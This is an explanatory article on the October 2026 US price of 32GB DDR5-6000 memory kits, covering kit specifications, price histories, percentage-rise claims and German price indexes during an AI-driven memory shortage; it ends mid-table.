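# The $450 memory kit: the price of 32GB of DDR5-6000 in the October 2026 shortage

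## What did Tom's Hardware report, and what is a 32GB DDR5-6000 kit?

On 14 October 2026 the cheapest 32GB DDR5-6000 memory kit on sale in the United States cost $449.97. Stephen Warwick, news editor of the computer-hardware site Tom's Hardware, reported the price in a short news item, *32GB of DDR5 6000 RAM now costs $450* (2026). A memory kit is a set of matched memory modules, here two of 16GB each, that plug into a PC's motherboard, its main circuit board. Warwick blamed the price on a shortage caused by demand from AI, and called it the worst milestone yet. The same type of kit had cost $400 in August. A slower 32GB DDR5-4800 kit cost $399 from the manufacturer Corsair on the day of the report. Warwick also wrote that memory prices had risen more than 500% since 2025, and linked higher parts prices to a fall in PC shipments.

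Tom's Hardware checks the price of this specification every day, and Warwick described it as a strong barometer of the whole industry because so many PC builders buy it. *32GB of DDR5 6000 RAM now costs $400*, which Warwick wrote for Tom's Hardware on 24 August, also drew on daily spot checks for deals on 2x16GB kits. A Corsair Vengeance kit passed $400 that day, at $401, when Corsair's DDR5-4800 kit cost $359. Over the next seven weeks, the DDR5-6000 price rose by about 12% and the DDR5-4800 price by about 11%. The two prices moved together, but two products over seven weeks are limited evidence that this specification tracks the whole industry.

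The checks run alongside a wider price tracker, Tom's Hardware's *The lowest priced RAM in 2026* (2026), which lists the lowest price at major US retailers for each type of kit, regardless of brand. Such figures are minimum prices, and the kit they refer to changes from week to week. On 24 September, Joe Shields reported in *This 32GB Corsair Vengeance DDR5-6000 memory is the cheapest kit available* that the cheapest DDR5-6000 kit he could find was a grey Corsair model, which cost $439 at the online shop Newegg, and only with a $40 promo code. Warwick did not name the brand or seller of the $449.97 kit in the 14 October article. Two days later, Best Buy was selling Corsair's Vengeance RGB kit of the same capacity and speed for $510, discounted from $546, according to TechRadar's *Corsair's 32GB DDR5 hits AMD and Intel's sweet spot for $510*. A shopper who wanted a particular model could easily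 have paid $60 more than Warwick's price, though one who bought memory in a bundle with other parts might have paid less.

### Memory, modules and kits

RAM is a computer's fast working memory. When someone opens a game, the computer copies the data it needs from the drive, which stores files permanently, into RAM, because the processor can reach RAM far more quickly. RAM uses DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) chips, which hold each bit of data as a small electric charge. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh it constantly, and the data is lost when the power goes off.

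One chip holds only a fraction of the memory a PC needs, so manufacturers mount several on a module, a narrow circuit board about 13 centimetres long that slots into the motherboard. Shoppers usually call it a stick. In *Corsair's Vengeance RGB DDR5 32GB memory receives a $108 price cut*, Bendle describes a typical 32GB kit as two matched 16GB sticks. Kits have two sticks rather than one because ordinary desktop processors have two separate paths to memory, called channels, and a module on each path doubles the rate at which data can move.

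### Reading the name

Sellers describe a kit with a string such as "32GB (2x16GB) DDR5-6000 CL36". The first part is the total capacity, and the part in brackets means that the kit has two 16GB modules.

DDR5 is the current standard for PC and server memory. DDR stands for "double data rate", because the module transfers data twice in each clock cycle. DDR4 is the previous standard. A motherboard takes one or the other, so the owner of a DDR4 machine cannot add DDR5 to it.

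The 6000 is the speed in millions of transfers per second (MT/s). Shops and reviewers often write "6,000MHz", which is imprecise because the memory makes two transfers per clock cycle, so the clock runs at 3,000MHz.

CL36 means a CAS latency of 36 clock cycles, counted from a command to read data until the data is available. The memory module manufacturer Kingston compares this delay to the wait between asking a librarian for a book and getting it. At the same speed, a lower CL number is better. CL numbers for modules of different speeds must be converted into time before they can be compared, because a faster module has shorter cycles.

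Two short sums show what the extra speed is worth. The first gives peak bandwidth, the most data that a module can move in a second. Each transfer carries 8 bytes, so:

- at 6000 MT/s: 6,000 million × 8 bytes = 48 GB/s per module
- at 4800 MT/s: 4,800 million × 8 bytes = 38.4 GB/s per module

Some product names include the peak bandwidth. "PC5-48000" means DDR5 with a peak of 48,000 megabytes per second, which is the same as DDR5-6000. Two modules on two channels double the peak to 96 GB/s, compared with 76.8 GB/s for two modules of DDR5-4800. Real programs get less than these theoretical maximums.

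The second sum gives the delay. Crucial's *About Memory*, a guide from a brand of the chipmaker Micron, has the general rule: multiply the length of a clock cycle by the number of cycles. In nanoseconds (billionths of a second) a cycle lasts 2000 divided by the speed in MT/s, so the delay is CL × 2000 / speed:

- CL36 at 6000 MT/s: 36 × 2000 / 6000 = 12 ns
- CL40 at 4800 MT/s: 40 × 2000 / 4800 = about 16.7 ns

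TechRadar's *As RAM prices soar, this fast 32GB TeamGroup DDR5-6400 kit* (2026) lists Corsair's 32GB DDR5-4800 Vengeance kit as CL40. The calculation covers only the last step of a read. The chip may first have to open the right row of its storage grid, and the numbers after the first in a full listing, such as 36-44-44-96, describe those other waits.

On paper, a CL36 kit at 6000 MT/s has 25% more bandwidth and 28% less delay than the DDR5-4800 kit, and the price difference on 14 October was about 13%. Warwick did not give the CL of the $449.97 kit, but the cheapest DDR5-6000 kits in late September and late November were both CL38. The November kit was a Team Group model, reported in Tom's Hardware's *The cheapest 32GB DDR5-6000 RAM kit on the market is on sale*. At CL38 the delay is 12.7 ns, still about a quarter less than the DDR5-4800 kit's.

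The same calculations apply to other kits on sale that month, several of which Tom's Hardware listed in its 5 October round-up, *These 32GB DDR5 memory kits are the cheapest available on the market*.

| 2x16GB kit | Price, seller and date (October 2026) | Peak bandwidth per module | Delay | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corsair DDR5-4800 CL40 | $399, Corsair, 14th | 38.4 GB/s | 16.7 ns | Tom's Hardware |
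| Team Group DDR5-5200 CL40 | $389.99, Newegg with promo code, 5th | 41.6 GB/s | 15.4 ns | Tom's Hardware |
| Corsair DDR5-5600 CL40 | $409, Corsair, 16th | 44.8 GB/s | 14.3 ns | Bendle |
| Corsair DDR5-6000 CL36 | $510, Best Buy, 16th | 48 GB/s | 12 ns | TechRadar |
| Corsair DDR5-6000 CL30 | $459.99, Newegg with promo code, 5th | 48 GB/s | 10 ns | Tom's Hardware |
| Team Group DDR5-6400 CL38 | $459.99, Newegg with promo code, 5th | 51.2 GB/s | 11.9 ns | Tom's Hardware |

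Price follows speed only roughly. The $510 kit is slower to respond than the $459.99 Corsair kit, but it adds coloured lighting and a settings profile for AMD processors. The DDR5-5200 kit cost less than the DDR5-4800 one because of a promo code.

How much of this a user would notice depends on what they use the computer for. The best evidence is TechPowerUp's 2024 *DDR5 Memory Performance Scaling with AMD Zen 5*, which tested six memory speeds in the same applications and games on an AMD Ryzen 9 9950X processor. DDR5-4800 and DDR5-5600 were significantly slower than the faster settings overall, but the gap was marginal in some benchmarks because the processor found most of its data in its cache, a small store of very fast memory on the chip. AMD's X3D processors, which many gamers buy, have an especially large cache and so depend less on RAM speed. Bendle, a deals writer, goes further and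 says the average user would not perceive the gain from faster kits in most situations. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but the cache results are consistent with it.

### Why 6000 MT/s, and why 32GB

Nearly every article about this type of kit uses the phrase "sweet spot". The phrase goes back to the 2022 launch of the Ryzen 7000 series by AMD, one of the two big makers of PC processors. TweakTown's *AMD: yeah, so DDR5-6000 is the sweet spot* quotes AMD's Robert Hallock explaining it on the chat service Discord.

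The technical reason is the memory controller, the circuit inside the processor that handles all traffic with RAM and runs on its own clock. With DDR5-6000, the memory clock runs at 3,000MHz, and the controller in a Ryzen processor can match it (a 1:1 ratio). With much faster memory, the controller cannot match the memory's clock and drops to half of it (1:2). At DDR5-8000, for example, the memory runs at 4,000MHz and the controller at 2,000MHz. Data then waits longer at the controller, which cancels some or all of the gain from the faster memory. A third clock governs the links between the parts of the processor. Hallock advised leaving it on automatic, which sets it to 2,000MHz for DDR5-6000.

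TechPowerUp ran DDR5-6400 at 1:1 with good results but warned that not every processor can do this, because it depends on the quality of the individual chip and may need a higher voltage. For that reason, Tom's Hardware would not pick a DDR5-6400 kit first for a Ryzen machine, though the owner can set such a kit to run at 6000. In TechPowerUp's tests, DDR5-8000 was the fastest for games, by what the reviewer called a wafer-thin margin, but it cost a good deal more. The reviewer recommended DDR5-6000 for most users.

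All of this applies to AMD processors. Intel's usually accept faster memory, up to 6400 or 7200 MT/s according to Tom's Guide's *RAM prices are rough right now, but I found 5 DDR5 kits*. In games, though, the faster memory often adds very few frames per second for the extra money. A DDR5-6000 kit also works in an Intel PC, which helps explain why it became the default purchase for people building either kind of PC.

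Tom's Hardware's *32GB of DDR5 now costs $375 minimum* (2026) describes 32GB as the common choice for gaming and enthusiast PCs, and TechRadar considers it comfortable for games, multitasking and most content creation. Before the shortage, a cautious buyer might have chosen 64GB to be safe for some years, but that has become expensive. In late July 2026, 32GB of DDR5 cost $379 and a 64GB Corsair kit cost $699, according to Tom's Hardware's *One year into the AI-induced RAM apocalypse* (2026). The larger kit was slightly cheaper per gigabyte, at about $11 against $12, but cost $320 more in total.

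### The profiles that switch the speed on

A DDR5-6000 kit may run below 6000 MT/s unless the buyer changes a setting. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, defines default speeds and voltages for DDR5, and a new module starts at those defaults so that any compatible machine can boot the first time. Tom's Guide warns that the default can be as low as 4800 MT/s. A buyer who never changes the setting has paid for the faster kit but runs it at close to the speed of the $399 one.

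The faster settings are stored in a profile, a list of speed, delays and voltage that the module's manufacturer writes to a small chip on the module. Intel's profile format is XMP (Extreme Memory Profile). AMD's is EXPO (Extended Profiles for Overclocking), which AMD introduced with the Ryzen 7000 processors on 29 August 2022, according to SkatterBencher's *AMD Extended Profiles for Overclocking*. The user picks the profile from a menu in the BIOS, the motherboard's built-in setup program, and the PC applies it at every later start. Intel's *Redefine Gaming Performance* gives a limit of five profiles per DDR5 module, three from the manufacturer and two that the user can rewrite.

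Both companies promote this feature to gamers, but they class using it as overclocking, which means running a part beyond its official specification. AMD warns that overclocking will void any applicable AMD product warranty, even when done through AMD's own feature, and Intel warns that it may void the processor's warranty. Many kits carry profiles in both formats. The Corsair CL30 kit in the table has only an XMP profile, but according to Tom's Hardware it still reaches its speed on AMD boards.

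### Who makes the chips, and three kinds of price

Corsair and Team Group are module makers. They buy DRAM chips from other companies, mount them on circuit boards, test the modules and sell them under their own names. The large DRAM manufacturers are Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States. A module's brand doesn't reliably show who made its chips. Team Group lists several suppliers for the DDR5-6000 kit that was cheapest in late November, so a given kit may contain chips from any of the three.

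Micron also used to sell kits to the public, under the Crucial name. In December 2025 it announced that it would close that business to serve larger customers. According to Tom's Hardware, it wanted to focus on memory for companies and on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). To make HBM, manufacturers stack DRAM chips and place the stack right beside an AI processor. HBM does not fit in a home PC, but the same three companies make both HBM and the memory chips that home PCs use.

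News reports quote memory prices from different points in the supply chain. The contract price is what chipmakers agree with large buyers, usually by the quarter. The spot price is what traders pay for chips for immediate delivery. The retail price is what a shopper pays for a finished module or kit. The $449.97 price of 14 October is a retail price, so it includes the cost of the chips plus the costs and margins of the module maker and the shop.

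## How does $449.97 compare with earlier and later prices?

Before the shortage, a 32GB DDR5-6000 kit cost around $100 in the United States, or $90 in a good sale. The price of $449.97 on 14 October 2026 was five times that sale price. About half of the increase came in the autumn of 2025. Prices then showed no clear trend for half a year, with some kits getting cheaper, before climbing again from June 2026.

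The dated prices come mostly from news items and deals posts. Some are the lowest for DDR5-6000, and others are the lowest for 32GB of DDR5 at any speed. Many required a promo code.

### Prices before the shortage

In 2023 Tom's Hardware reviewed G.Skill's Trident Z5 Neo RGB, a premium DDR5-6000 kit, and complained that its $179 price included an early-adopter tax. Other kits may have cost much less at the time. In PC Gamer's *Yes, some DDR5 RAM prices have dropped recently* (March 2026), a hardware writer recalled paying around $90 for a Corsair Vengeance RGB kit three years earlier.

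By 1 May 2024, Newegg was selling a G.Skill Flare X5 DDR5-6000 kit for $90, a new low according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *This handsome 32GB DDR5-6000 RAM kit is down to $90 at Newegg*. During Amazon's Prime Day sale in July 2025, a Crucial Pro DDR5-6000 kit dropped from $119 to $90. So $90 was a realistic sale price in both years and is a fair baseline for measuring the rise.

The record lows are lower still, but harder to date. Tom's Hardware gives $72 as the lowest US price ever for a 32GB DDR5-6000 kit, without saying when or where it was available. An earlier version of the same tracker, Tom's Hardware's *RAM price tracking 2026* (2026), listed lows of $84 and $87 for two V-Color DDR5-6000 kits and $74 for a faster Patriot DDR5-6400 kit. Warwick used a low of $80 in both of his articles, but for different products. His August article gave it as the record low for a Corsair DDR5-6000 kit,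 according to the price-comparison site PCPartPicker, while his October article gave it as the old price of Corsair's DDR5-4800 kit.

### A steep rise, a pause and a second climb

Prices rose from this level in autumn 2025, as the AI-driven shortage took hold. An ordinary 32GB DDR5-6000 kit cost $100 to $200 that October, according to Tom's Hardware. Its later article *US RAM crisis hits boiling point* lists November prices for two DDR5-6000 kits: $269.99 for Silicon Power's XPower Storm and $280.99 for Corsair's Vengeance. Those prices were already about halfway from $90 to $450.

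PC Gamer looked up the price history of its writer's Corsair kit on Camelcamelcamel, a site that records Amazon's prices. The kit stayed at around $90 until November 2025, then jumped past $400 and peaked at about $440. The price of larger 64GB kits also rose abruptly in the last quarter of 2025, after staying just above $200 for most of 18 months, according to TechRadar's *Good news RAM prices seem to have finally stabilized*.

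Quick shoppers could still find lower prices. On Cyber Monday, 1 December, Newegg sold Patriot's 32GB Viper Venom DDR5-6000 kit for $209, while the nearest rival from a well-known brand cost $289. Tom's Hardware's *Grab this $209 Patriot 32GB DDR5-6000 RAM deal before it's gone* advised readers to buy quickly.

The rise slowed over the winter. In January, Tom's Hardware's *RAM prices show signs of levelling out* reported a plateau for DDR5-4800 and DDR5-5200 kits, while DDR5-6000 was still edging up. The cheapest DDR5-6000 kit in early February was a Crucial model sold by the retailer B&H Photo for $325.99, according to Bendle's *Snap up 32GB of Crucial Pro Overclocking RAM for $325.99*. Newegg listed the same kit for $74 more. By 11 March, no 32GB DDR5 kit of any speed cost less than $359.99.

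Some of the more expensive kits were getting cheaper at the same time. PC Gamer's Corsair kit fell from about $440 to $370 in early March. Another Corsair kit, one of three on sale at $359.99 that month, had fallen from $429.99, while the other two had gone up. The prices of cheap and expensive kits were converging in early 2026, so a tracker of minimum prices would have shown only the increases.

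Prices were lower in short sales. On 26 March Corsair sold a DDR5-6200 kit for $300.99, and Tom's Hardware's *Corsair's discounted 32GB Vengeance is the cheapest DDR5 on the market* soon carried a notice that the kit had sold out. Five days later B&H Photo offered a DDR5-6400 kit for $309.99 for less than a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *This 32GB Corsair Pro Overclocking kit is the cheapest DDR5 RAM*. Shoppers who missed these offers could buy a slower Corsair DDR5-6000 kit from Amazon for $369.99.

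The best DDR5-6000 offer of this period appeared no later than 25 May. Newegg took $55 off a Team Group kit and accepted a $90 promo code, which brought the price to $284.99. That was about a third below the list price of $429.99 given in Tom's Hardware's *Just $284.99 for 32GB of Team T-Create Classic DDR5-6000 RAM*.

The lowest price then began to rise again. Warwick reported on 3 June that the cheapest 32GB of DDR5 had stayed around $320 for some time before passing $350 in recent weeks. The cheapest options were now four Silicon Power kits, all DDR5-6000, at $374.97 each with a promo code. By late July, DDR5-6000 kits started at about $399, according to Tom's Hardware's *Corsair's Vengeance 32GB DDR5-5200 RAM becomes the cheapest 2x16GB kit*, although the discount shop Woot sold one for $339.99 around that time.

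The $401 Corsair kit of 24 August was also discounted. Three days later, Tom's Hardware's *$215 discount turns Corsair's DDR5-6000 Vengeance memory kit into the cheapest 32GB* gave its exact price as $401.99, down from $616.99. The kit then sold out, and the next cheapest cost $404.99. On 21 September the lowest price was $429, for a V-Color kit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Snag the least expensive 32GB DDR5-6000 memory kit available for only $429*. By the 24th that kit had gone up to $439, the same price as the Corsair kit that Shields found.

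The table shows the main prices up to 14 October, all for 32GB kits. The fourth column gives the group in which each kit was cheapest, and a dash in the fifth means the report mentioned no promo code.

| Date | Kit and seller | Price | Cheapest among | Promo code | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | G.Skill Trident Z5 Neo RGB DDR5-6000, price at review | $179 | Not the cheapest | – | Tom's Hardware |
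| By 1 May 2024 | G.Skill Flare X5 DDR5-6000, Newegg | $90 | DDR5-6000 | – | Rock Paper Shotgun |
| July 2025 | Crucial Pro DDR5-6000, Amazon sale | $90 | Not stated | – | Tom's Hardware |
| November 2025 | Silicon Power XPower Storm DDR5-6000, US shops | $269.99 | Not stated | – | Tom's Hardware |
| 1 December 2025 | Patriot Viper Venom DDR5-6000, Newegg | $209 | Any speed | – | Tom's Hardware |
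| About 3 February 2026 | Crucial Pro Overclocking DDR5-6000, B&H Photo | $325.99 | DDR5-6000 | – | Bendle |
| By 11 March 2026 | Three kits, DDR5-6000 and DDR5-6400, US shops | $359.99 | Any speed | – | Tom's Hardware |
| 26 March 2026 | Corsair Vengeance DDR5-6200, Corsair | $300.99 | Any speed | – | Tom's Hardware |
| By 25 May 2026 | Team Group T-Create Classic DDR5-6000, Newegg | $284.99 | DDR5-6000 | Yes | Tom's Hardware |
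| 3 June 2026 | Four Silicon Power DDR5-6000 kits, seller not named | $374.97 | Any speed | Yes | Tom's Hardware |
| 24 August 2026 | Corsair Vengeance DDR5-6000, Corsair | $401 | DDR5-6000 | – | Tom's Hardware |
| 21 September 2026 | V-Color Manta XSky DDR5-6000, Newegg | $429 | DDR5-6000 | Yes | Tom's Hardware |
| 24 September 2026 | Corsair Vengeance DDR5-6000, Newegg | $439 | DDR5-6000 | Yes | Shields |
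| 14 October 2026 | DDR5-6000, brand and seller not named | $449.97 | DDR5-6000 | – | Tom's Hardware |

The second climb was much slower than the first. The price rose by $75 in the 19 weeks from 3 June to 14 October, and part of that may only reflect a promo code that lowered the June price. In autumn 2025, kit prices had risen by more than twice as much in a month or two. But the second climb was speeding up. The price rose about 7% in the twelve weeks to 24 August, then 12.5% in the next seven weeks, from August's round $400 to $449.97.

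The lowest price for a kit of any speed rose less. The cheapest kit in late July was a DDR5-5200 kit at $379.99, and on 5 October it was another DDR5-5200 kit at $389.99 with a discount code. Buyers willing to accept slower memory avoided most of the late-summer increase.

### Did prices rise by "more than 500%"?

Warwick gave no starting price for his October claim of a rise of more than 500% since 2025, and the answer depends heavily on which one a reader picks. To get a percentage rise, divide the new price by the old one, subtract 1 and multiply by 100. For $449.97 the results are:

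| Starting price | Where it comes from | New price as a multiple | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $72 | Record low for any 32GB DDR5-6000 kit, undated | 6.25 times | 525% |
| $80 | Record low for one Corsair DDR5-6000 kit, undated | 5.62 times | 462% |
| $90 | Crucial Pro DDR5-6000 on sale, July 2025 | 5 times | 400% |
| $100 | Bottom of the usual range, October 2025 | 4.5 times | 350% |
| $200 | Top of the usual range, October 2025 | 2.25 times | 125% |

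It is easy to forget to subtract the original price when calculating a percentage increase. A kit that goes from $80 to $160 costs twice as much, but its price has risen by 100%. Likewise, $449.97 is 5.6 times $80 but only about 460% more, so "up 560%" would overstate the rise by 100 percentage points.

A 500% rise means six times the original price, so a $449.97 kit would have to have started at just under $75. Only the $72 record is that low, and it may not date from 2025. Measured from the July 2025 sale price of $90, the rise is 400%, which is a better figure for this type of kit. Warwick's own claim in August, that the Corsair kit had risen a full 400% from its $80 low, was sounder, since $401 is about five times $80.

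But his October sentence was about RAM in general, and some products did rise that much. The Trident Z5 Neo RGB kit that cost $179 in 2023 later fell to $100, then rose 500% to $599.99 by the start of August 2026.

Prices rose more for larger kits. The record low for a 64GB DDR5-6000 kit is $159, according to Tom's Hardware. BottleneckPC's *Best RAM Deals November 2026* (2026), a price guide from a small PC-building site, listed the cheapest at $999.99 on 10 November 2026, a rise of 529%. The record low for 128GB is $329. Warwick found 128GB of DDR5 in shops for $3,399 in August, about ten times as much, though the two prices may not refer to the same model.

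At $449.97, the 32GB kit costs $14.06 per gigabyte, compared with $2.81 for the $90 kit of July 2025. BottleneckPC found that 64GB kits were still slightly cheaper per gigabyte in July but had lost that advantage by 10 November. The cheapest DDR5 then cost $15.62 per gigabyte in a 16GB kit, $15.16 in a 32GB kit and $15.62 in a 64GB kit.

### Was October the peak?

Prices showed no clear peak by early December. In mid-November, Amazon's prices were well above their September level, while Newegg's had hardly moved.

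BottleneckPC counts only kits that Amazon or the manufacturer sells directly. On that basis, the cheapest 32GB DDR5-6000 kit on 10 November was a Corsair Vengeance RS at $484.99, about 8% more than Warwick's October price. Nine days later that kit cost $613.99, and a Patriot Viper Venom kit with a CAS latency of 30 had become the cheapest at $487.99. The Patriot kit had cost about $395 on 18 September, so its price had risen by 24% in two months.

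These prices are not directly comparable with the $449.97, because Tom's Hardware also includes other shops, and either site's price can be the lower one. In September, BottleneckPC's price was $395. Three days later, Tom's Hardware reported $429 as the lowest price at Newegg or Amazon for a kit with the same speed and CAS latency. Either the Patriot kit's price had risen by then or Tom's Hardware had missed it.

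Prices were steadier for two kits that appeared in deals posts both before and after mid-October. Team Group's Vulcan Eco DDR5-6400 kit cost $549.99 at Newegg before its promo code on 5 October, and about the same on 24 November. The code was worth $10 more in November, so the price after the discount fell from about $460 to about $450. The V-Color kit from September rose from $469.99 to about $480 before its code, but that code was also worth $10 more in November, so buyers still paid about $430.

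The lowest price of the Black Friday sales was $419.99 at Newegg, for a Patriot Viper Venom DDR5-6000 kit with a CAS latency of 36. Tom's Hardware's *These are the four cheapest 32GB DDR5 memory kits we've found* listed it on 24 November, and TechRadar's *Patriot's Viper Venom kit is the cheapest way to get 32GB* reported that it was still on offer on Black Friday, the 27th. This was 7% less than the October price, but it included a $40 promo code. Without the code the kit cost $459.99, 2% more than in October, so the deal is weak evidence that prices had started to fall. Many other 32GB kits cost more than $500 that week. The $209 kit at Newegg on the previous Cyber Monday was also a Viper Venom DDR5-6000, so even the best Black Friday price was double that of a year earlier.

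Small differences between these figures mean little. Tom's Hardware recommended the Patriot kit at $420 and, in another article the same day, called a $439 Team Group kit the cheapest DDR5-6000 on the market. A day later, its tracker had DDR5-6000 kits starting at $430. One site's figure for the cheapest kit thus varied by nearly $20 within two days, so the move from $439 in late September to $449.97 in mid-October could be partly chance, though the rise from $90 is too large to explain that way.

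In early December, prices were back at or above the October level. Williams, in *Even the god of thunder can't hammer down RAM prices*, reported that Best Buy sold a Lexar Thor DDR5-6000 kit for $449.99 without a code on 2 December, two cents more than Warwick's kit. The next day, a Corsair Vengeance DDR5-6000 kit cost $480 with a code at Newegg, according to TechRadar's *Corsair Vengeance 32GB DDR5-6000 RAM deal*.

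The shops advertised these as savings of $80 and $110 from earlier prices of $529.99 and $590. Such earlier prices are a poor guide to what people had been paying. Tom's Hardware warns that retailers calculate them differently, sometimes from a 90-day average and sometimes from an "estimated value". Neither December article presented its kit as the cheapest on sale, so shoppers may have found one for less.

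## Do other trackers and other countries show the same rise?

Other trackers and other countries show roughly the same rise. On two German websites that track fixed lists of memory products, prices in autumn 2026 averaged about five times their level before the shortage. The cheapest US kit had also risen fivefold from its July 2025 sale price. Trackers' figures still differ by tens of dollars, or tens of percentage points, because each tracker has its own rules about which prices to include.

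### Four ways to measure a memory price

Tom's Hardware looks for the cheapest listing of the day. This shows how little a shopper could pay, but it depends on a single offer, so a one-day sale lowers the figure and a sell-out raises it even if every other price stays the same. Tom's Hardware warns that the best deals often sell out within seconds, and that scalpers and automated shopping bots take much of what is left. The lowest price may therefore be genuine but available to very few shoppers.

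The price-comparison site PCPartPicker charts the average price of many listings. A single odd offer barely changes the average, but expensive kits that few people buy raise it. In the week of the $449.97 report, PCPartPicker and Tom's Hardware gave very different prices for older DDR4 memory. MeinMMO's *DDR4-RAM galt lange als Hoffnung vieler Spieler* (2026) cited a PCPartPicker price of about $300 on 13 October for a 2x16GB DDR4-3200 kit. Three days later, Tom's Hardware's tracker listed 32GB of DDR4-3200 from $198, according to 24tv.ua's *Оперативная память подорожала вдвое за шесть лет из-за спроса со стороны ИИ* (2026). The gap of about $100 came from comparing a typical price with the lowest one. For DDR5-4800, the two methods gave similar prices. PCPartPicker's range was $400 to $450, and Corsair was selling a kit for $399.

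Two trackers that look for the cheapest kit can still disagree. In the second half of November, BottleneckPC's lowest price for 32GB of DDR5-6000 was $68 above the one Tom's Hardware found, because BottleneckPC leaves out Newegg. Newegg's kit, which was slightly slower, was $28 cheaper before a promo code took off another $40.

Software that reads only the price on the product page can also miss promo codes. TechRadar's *Last-minute Cyber Monday RAM deals 2026* (2026) included a 32GB kit that cost $439.99 with a $70 code, which such software would have recorded as $509.99. "Was" prices are even less reliable. Best Buy listed a "was" price of $529.99 for the Lexar Thor kit both on 30 November, when the kit cost $429.99, and two days later, when it cost $449.99.

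Another method is to follow one product's price over time, which removes differences in brand, latency and lighting, but a single product's price can move against the market. A Kingston kit in Germany got €14 cheaper between mid-September and mid-October 2026, while a Patriot kit of the same size and speed went up by €40. Products also disappear. Tom's Hardware's *New report shows RAM prices are continuing to fall in Germany* found no new offers on Amazon for one item that had cost $64 in August 2025.

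The German site 3DCenter publishes an index of the average price of a fixed set of about 20 DDR5 kits, with July 2025 as 100. It takes its prices from the comparison site Geizhals and leaves out eBay and Amazon Marketplace, where independent sellers set their own prices, according to Neowin's *DDR5 memory prices surge 440% since July* (2026). When ordinary shops run out, the only offer left may be a reseller's at a far higher price, and including it would make the index jump because of a price that few buyers paid.

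The result still depends on which kits are tracked. 3DCenter's basket includes many capacities and speeds, and Wccftech's *Germany Misses Out On DDR5 RAM Price Relief* (2026) named a single type of kit, 2x48GB of DDR5-6400, as the main influence on the average in the spring. If 20 kits count equally, a 20% rise in one of them lifts the average by 1%, which is as much as the index rose in May or in June.

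### The 3DCenter index

KOCPC's *DDR5 memory prices continue to rise* (2026) lists the index for most months up to June 2026. The March figure comes from Wccftech's *Germany Witnesses The First DDR5 Price Drop In Months* (2026), and Notebookcheck (2026) reported the small changes in spring. The summer figures come from Digital Citizen's *German DDR5 Memory Prices Reach 448 Percent of July 2025 Levels* (2026) and TechRadar's *DDR5 RAM pricing appears to be spiralling out of control even more* (2026).

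| Month | Index (July 2025 = 100) | Change from the month before |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 100 | – |
| August 2025 | 102 | +2% |
| September 2025 | 103 | +1% |
| October 2025 | 119 | +16% |
| November 2025 | 179 | +50% |
| December 2025 | 345 | +93% |
| January 2026 | 440 | +28% |
| February 2026 | 440 | 0% |
| March 2026 | 408 | −7% |
| April 2026 | – | 0% |
| May 2026 | – | +1% |
| June 2026 | 419 | +1% |
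| July 2026 | 448 | +7% |
| August 2026 | 486 | +8% |
| September 2026 | 544 | +12% |

German prices followed the same pattern as US prices, with a steep rise in late 2025, a pause in the spring and a second climb from June. The pause was clearer in Germany, where prices fell in March. Reports of the index differ slightly. For example, TrendForce's *Germany DDR5 Prices Near 5X YoY in August* (2026) gives 445 for July instead of 448.

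An index of 544 means that prices were 5.44 times their July 2025 level, a rise of 444%. Several outlets reported the index itself as the percentage rise. TechRadar wrote that DDR5 was "544% up", and *Noch kein Ende in Sicht* (Niederste-Berg, 2026) reported August's 486 as a rise of up to 486%. Neowin's headline did the same with January's 440. The Russian site iXBT correctly put prices at 544% of the old level in *За прошедший месяц DDR5 выросла в цене сильнее всего за этот год*.

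Index points are easy to misread too. The index rose 58 points between August and September, but that is only 12% from a base of 486. January's rise was larger in percentage terms, at 28%, although part of it came in the second half of December. iXBT nevertheless called September's rise the strongest of the year.

### ComputerBase and the price of single kits

Michael Günsch of the German hardware site ComputerBase records the prices of a sample of memory kits in the middle of each month and compares them with mid-September 2025. On 16 October, two days after the Tom's Hardware report, he reported in *Speicherpreise im Check* that the kits cost on average more than five times as much as in September 2025. A month earlier, the average price had risen 370%, to 4.7 times the old price. By mid-November it had risen 446%, to about 5.5 times. Some kits then cost more than six times their old price,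 while others had become slightly cheaper, Günsch reported.

In September 2026, 3DCenter's index implied a rise of 444%, well above the 370% in the other German series, ComputerBase's. Measured from September 2025, when it already stood at 103, 3DCenter's index had risen 428%, so the starting month explains little of the gap. Most of the remaining 58 percentage points must come from which products each site tracks and how it averages them. ComputerBase's sample includes a DDR4 kit, G.Skill's Aegis, which had gone up by only 205%, from €69 to €210, according to Günsch. 3DCenter has a separate index for DDR4.

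ComputerBase also publishes the price of each kit, so its figures allow a direct comparison with the American one. These five are all 2x16GB DDR5-6000 kits:

| Kit | 15 September 2025 | 14 August 2026 | 16 September 2026 | 15 October 2026 | Rise since September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crucial Pro Overclocking | €84 | €400 | €444 | €490 | 485% |
| Patriot Viper Venom | €87 | €429 | €449 | €489 | 463% |
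| Kingston Fury Beast | €114 | €523 | €593 | €579 | 408% |
| Corsair Vengeance | €118 | €520 | €539 | €585 | 396% |
| Corsair Vengeance RGB | €126 | €527 | €549 | €599 | 375% |

The average price of the five kits rose from €106 to €548, or 5.2 times as much. The two cheapest kits rose the most in percentage terms, so a tracker of minimum prices would have shown a larger increase, from €84 for the Crucial kit to €489 for the Patriot, or 5.8 times as much. The recent climb was similar in both countries. The five kits rose 14% on average between mid-August and mid-October, and the cheapest US kit rose 12% between 24 August and 14 October.

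The Patriot kit appears to be the same model that BottleneckPC tracked in the United States. Between mid-September and mid-November, its German price rose by 13%, to €509, while the US price rose by 24%. After allowing for tax, the US price was slightly lower than the German price in mid-September and probably higher by mid-November.

### Prices abroad, with and without tax

American shops advertise prices without sales tax, which varies by state and is zero in a few. At a rate of 8%, the $449.97 kit costs $486 at the checkout. Shops in Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan normally include tax in the prices they show consumers, at standard rates of 19%, 20% and 10%. Dividing by 1.19, 1.20 or 1.10 gives the price before tax, which for the €489 Patriot kit is €411.

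The German kit's price in dollars depends on the exchange rate. In the Notebookcheck article *RAM-Preise*, Jakobi (2026) converted $430 to about €400, which implies $1.075 to the euro. At that rate the kit cost $442 before tax, 2% less than Warwick's. At $1.17 to the euro it would have cost $481, 7% more than Warwick's. Published conversions are not always reliable. MeinMMO converted $300 to about €270 but $400 to about €300, and no single rate gives both.

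The table uses Jakobi's rate for the euro and assumes a round $1.30 to the pound.

| Country and date (2026) | 32GB DDR5-6000 kit | Price with tax | Price before tax | In dollars before tax | Reported by |
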